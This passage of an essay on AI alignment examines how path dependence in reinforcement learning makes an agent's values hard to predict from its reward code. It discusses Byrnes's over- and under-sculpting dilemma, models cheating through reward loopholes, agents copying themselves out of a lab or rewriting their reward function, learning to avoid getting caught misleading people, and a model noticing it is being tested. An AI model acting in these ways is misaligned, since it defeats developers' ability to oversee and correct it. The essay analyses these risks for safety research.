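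Byrnes explains in *Reward Function Design* (2025) that complex plans generally have to satisfy the learned value function. The reward function affects the agent's values only after the agent has acted. For most plans, this is soon enough to correct a mistake, but it is too late if the agent plans to copy itself out of the laboratory or rewrite its own reward function. People do something comparable to the latter when they take a drug such as naltrexone, which makes opioids less rewarding, to bring their reward system into line with what they already want.

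Learning can also affect the reward itself. If the reward is a person's rating, an agent that simulates a plan has to guess the rating, and two agents with different experience of people may guess differently. Byrnes thinks the brain builds learned guesses into its reward signals. Genes can specify a detector for a large spider in plain view, but not for one that a person only knows is nearby. If only the detector produced displeasure, someone near a spider could feel better by closing their eyes. He suggests that a learned predictor also triggers real displeasure when the spider is hidden. Someone who knew only the innate part of such a reward function could not list everything that would trigger it.

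The objection does succeed for an agent that can simulate far enough and whose reward code needs no learned input. Such an agent's values would match the code exactly, including any mistakes in it.

### Are the remaining differences harmless?

Many of the differences in values that come from training order are unimportant. If two routes to the dock are equally short, it doesn't matter which one a robot prefers. The argument requires only that some differences matter outside training, but its importance depends on how many do.

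In another of its toy models, Geodesic replaced actions with motives. One motive usually led to failure. An aligned motive and a misaligned one did equally well in training, but the misaligned one did badly in a new situation. Three runs with different initial mixtures of motives had indistinguishable training records, but only the run that began with more of the aligned motive did well afterwards. This shows how a harmful difference could stay hidden, but not how common such differences are, because Geodesic built the harm into the model.

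Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several motives that would all help an AI do well in training. For example, an AI might care about its reward for a whole episode or about the return credited to a single action. Reward-seeking is only one of these motives, and there is no particular reason to think it is the most likely.

Even when an agent pursues reward, reading the reward code may not be enough to predict its behavior. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that wants its grader's approval has nothing to aim for when there is no grader. A person who knew the grading rules could predict how the model would behave with a grader, but not without one.

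The harm also depends on what the agent can do. A robot that likes lamps may waste a few minutes in the wrong room. A more capable agent could act on an unintended value before anyone noticed, so the same variation between runs would be more dangerous.

### Byrnes's dilemma

If path dependence comes from stopping training too soon, continuing until the agent's values match its reward function should remove it. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting, because the values will then match the reward function's flaws too. For instance, if the reward depends on people's approval, a powerful agent could earn it by forcing them to approve. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models trained in four games, each with a different loophole, often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

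Under-sculpting means stopping the updates before this happens. The agent then keeps whatever desires it has acquired, which depend on its path. Byrnes sees drawbacks to both approaches. An over-sculpted agent is easier to reason about in advance but more likely to exploit errors in the reward function. An under-sculpted agent may not exploit those errors, but its desires are harder to predict.

Geodesic's models include a case where both halves of the dilemma appear in one training run. An honest attempt at a task earns 0.8 on average, because the model cannot solve every problem, while cheating always earns 1. Suppose the model already makes one kind of attempt or the other every time. However rarely it cheats at first, exact average updates will eventually make it cheat nearly always. But the starting rate has a large effect on how long this takes:

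| Initial rate of cheating | Time until half of attempts are cheating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 unit |
| 1% | 8 units |
| 0.1% | 76 units |

The reward code is the same in all three cases, but a developer who stopped after 20 units would get a mostly honest model if the initial rate was 0.1% and a cheating one in the other two cases.

Byrnes doubts that stopping training at the right time would be enough. Early stopping reduces ordinary overfitting because a learner tends to pick up the main pattern before the noise. With values, it may pick up the unwanted version first. Byrnes expects an AGI to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because getting caught is more directly connected to how annoyed people look.

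He is more interested in methods that block only some updates. In one proposal, programmers would find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside the AGI, turn it directly into a very strong desire, and prevent later learning from weakening it or creating a competing desire. He has become more pessimistic about this plan since publishing it in 2023.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) tests a selective limit on present-day models. When an automated monitor detects cheating, the method confines the resulting update to a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this prevented cheating, including some kinds that the monitor could not detect, and the models still learned the intended task. A method like this may avoid part of the dilemma, but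 predicting the result would also require knowing what the monitor catches, since the final model depends on it.

One commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the two terms suggest a middle ground that avoids both problems, whereas an agent can have both at once. By the time its updates stop, it may have learned to exploit one flaw in the reward function and also acquired an accidental desire that more training would have removed.

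### The minor and the major peril

Byrnes calls path dependence the "minor" peril of under-sculpting. He admits that if an AGI locks in its own desires, the result could depend on its environment and perhaps even its random seed, but he thinks people could still make some reasonable guesses. He also thinks the problem arises mainly when the AGI itself prevents updates, and less when programmers insert a desire or build limits into the learning algorithm.

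The main danger is what he calls concept extrapolation. Concepts such as "helpfulness" and "human flourishing" are loose bundles of associations that can conflict in unfamiliar situations. His example is talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, which fits some of the associations but not others. A person facing such a new case would think about it from several angles and keep consulting their innate social reactions. An AGI without such reactions might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the old concept with new ones that it did not care about.

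Ranking the perils this way makes sense. Even if path dependence were gone and every training run produced exactly the same desire for human flourishing, nobody would know what that desire would lead to in a world transformed by new technology.

Some readers thought Byrnes overstated the major peril. One argued that language models already reason well about unfamiliar moral questions, with intuitions that come partly from human culture. Byrnes replied that he might have been thinking about part of the problem in the wrong way. He still expects AGI to come from a system that does not learn by imitating human data. He also admits that he expects blatant failures more because of a general impression than a precise argument.

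Others could argue that Byrnes understates the minor one. A commenter compared writing a reward function to editing a baby's genes in the hope of raising the next Nelson Mandela, and thought developers should instead teach an AI over time, much as parents raise a child. Byrnes replied by citing evidence from twins, which he thinks shows that upbringing has little lasting effect on personality. That reply is weaker for an AGI that can protect its early desires, because people can do little to keep their own desires from changing.

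The two perils also overlap. If two copies of an AGI react differently to a new situation because their concepts formed differently, the failure of extrapolation is also a case of path dependence. Someone who counts such cases as path dependence will consider it a larger problem than Byrnes does.

### What remains predictable

The reward code is most useful for ruling values out. For example, training AlphaZero with +1 for a win should not produce an agent that tries to lose. More generally, a desire is unlikely to survive long training if it lowers the agent's reward in situations that the agent continues to meet often and learn from. In the dock-and-lamp example, failure disappears in every run, but the reward code does not determine which of the other two options replaces it.

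A developer may be able to predict how likely each of the remaining values is. "Nine in ten agents trained this way will prefer docks" is a useful forecast, even if nobody can say what the next agent will prefer. Such a forecast needs data from earlier runs or a tested model of the training process. An average is not enough, because an average preference of zero could mean that every agent is indifferent, or that half strongly prefer one option and half strongly prefer the other.

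Checking an agent's values midway through training can narrow the forecast for that agent. The check's reliability depends on how much reward the competing motives earn. When heading for docks and heading for lamps earn the same reward, the robot's preference at a 50% success rate shows which preference it will end up with, since the exact average updates never reverse it. When cheating earns more than honest work, a check made while cheating is still rare gives the wrong forecast. The o3 run may be an example, because the early version's promise-keeping depended much less on its grader than the late version's did.

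### Making the code a better guide

Resets can remove habits that a network formed by overfitting its early data. They don't change the stored data, so a robot that has recorded only docks with lamps will still have no evidence that separates the two. The new random weights might even turn a dock-seeker into a lamp-seeker. Resets also cause temporary drops in performance, which could be dangerous in a working system. The main experiments with resets measured reward, so they provide little evidence about whether resets make agents' goals more alike.

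Larger batches of attempts and smaller learning steps make training depend less on luck, but they require more computation. In Geodesic's simulations, runs from the same starting point ended closer together with these settings. The result still depends on the agent's initial tendencies, but a developer can measure those before training begins.

Varied training deals with the problem more directly, because it can include situations in which competing values earn different rewards, such as a dock without a lamp. But somebody has to think of these situations and build them, and variety that leaves them out will not help. According to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), reinforcement learning for leading language models already uses about a million environments.

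Variety may have another drawback. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, variety favoured reward-seeking. If real models behave the same way, variety would make the reward code a better guide to the agent's behaviour under supervision, because the agent would be seeking reward, but this would also give it a reason to exploit the code's flaws.

### How many runs are enough?

Repeating the training with different random seeds does not make agents more alike, but it reveals how much they differ. The difficulty is rare outcomes. Suppose a training procedure produces an agent with an unwanted preference once in 500 runs, roughly the rate suggested by the single outlier among 512 maze agents. The chance that n independent runs all miss it is (499/500)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a developer needs this to be no more than 0.05, which gives

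n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.998) ≈ 1,497

or about 1,500 runs. Smaller numbers give much less assurance:

| Independent runs | Chance of seeing a 1-in-500 outcome | Highest rate still plausible if no run shows the outcome (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 26% |
| 100 | 18% | 3% |
| 500 | 63% | 0.6% |
| 1,497 | 95% | 0.2% |

These figures assume that the test always detects the unwanted preference. If it detects it only half the time, the developer needs about 3,000 runs. Any substantial change to the reward code, the network or the tasks may also change the rate, so the developer then has to restart the count.

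Training 1,500 times is practical for small agents in mazes but not for the largest language models. Lambert reports that big reinforcement learning runs use more than 10,000 processors for weeks. One model, Beam, trained this way for four weeks on about 10,500 processors. Repeating that stage 1,500 times on the same processors would take about 115 years. Developers could train many smaller versions instead, but a preference that appears once in 500 small models may be more or less common in large ones.

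A developer who plans to release only one model may learn more by testing it thoroughly than by training others like it, because tests can show whether training went wrong for that model, while repeated runs estimate how often it goes wrong. But the tests have to cover the situations that matter, and a capable model may notice that it is being tested. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between its user's preferences and its grader's as a test, and wrote its code in the user's preferred style.
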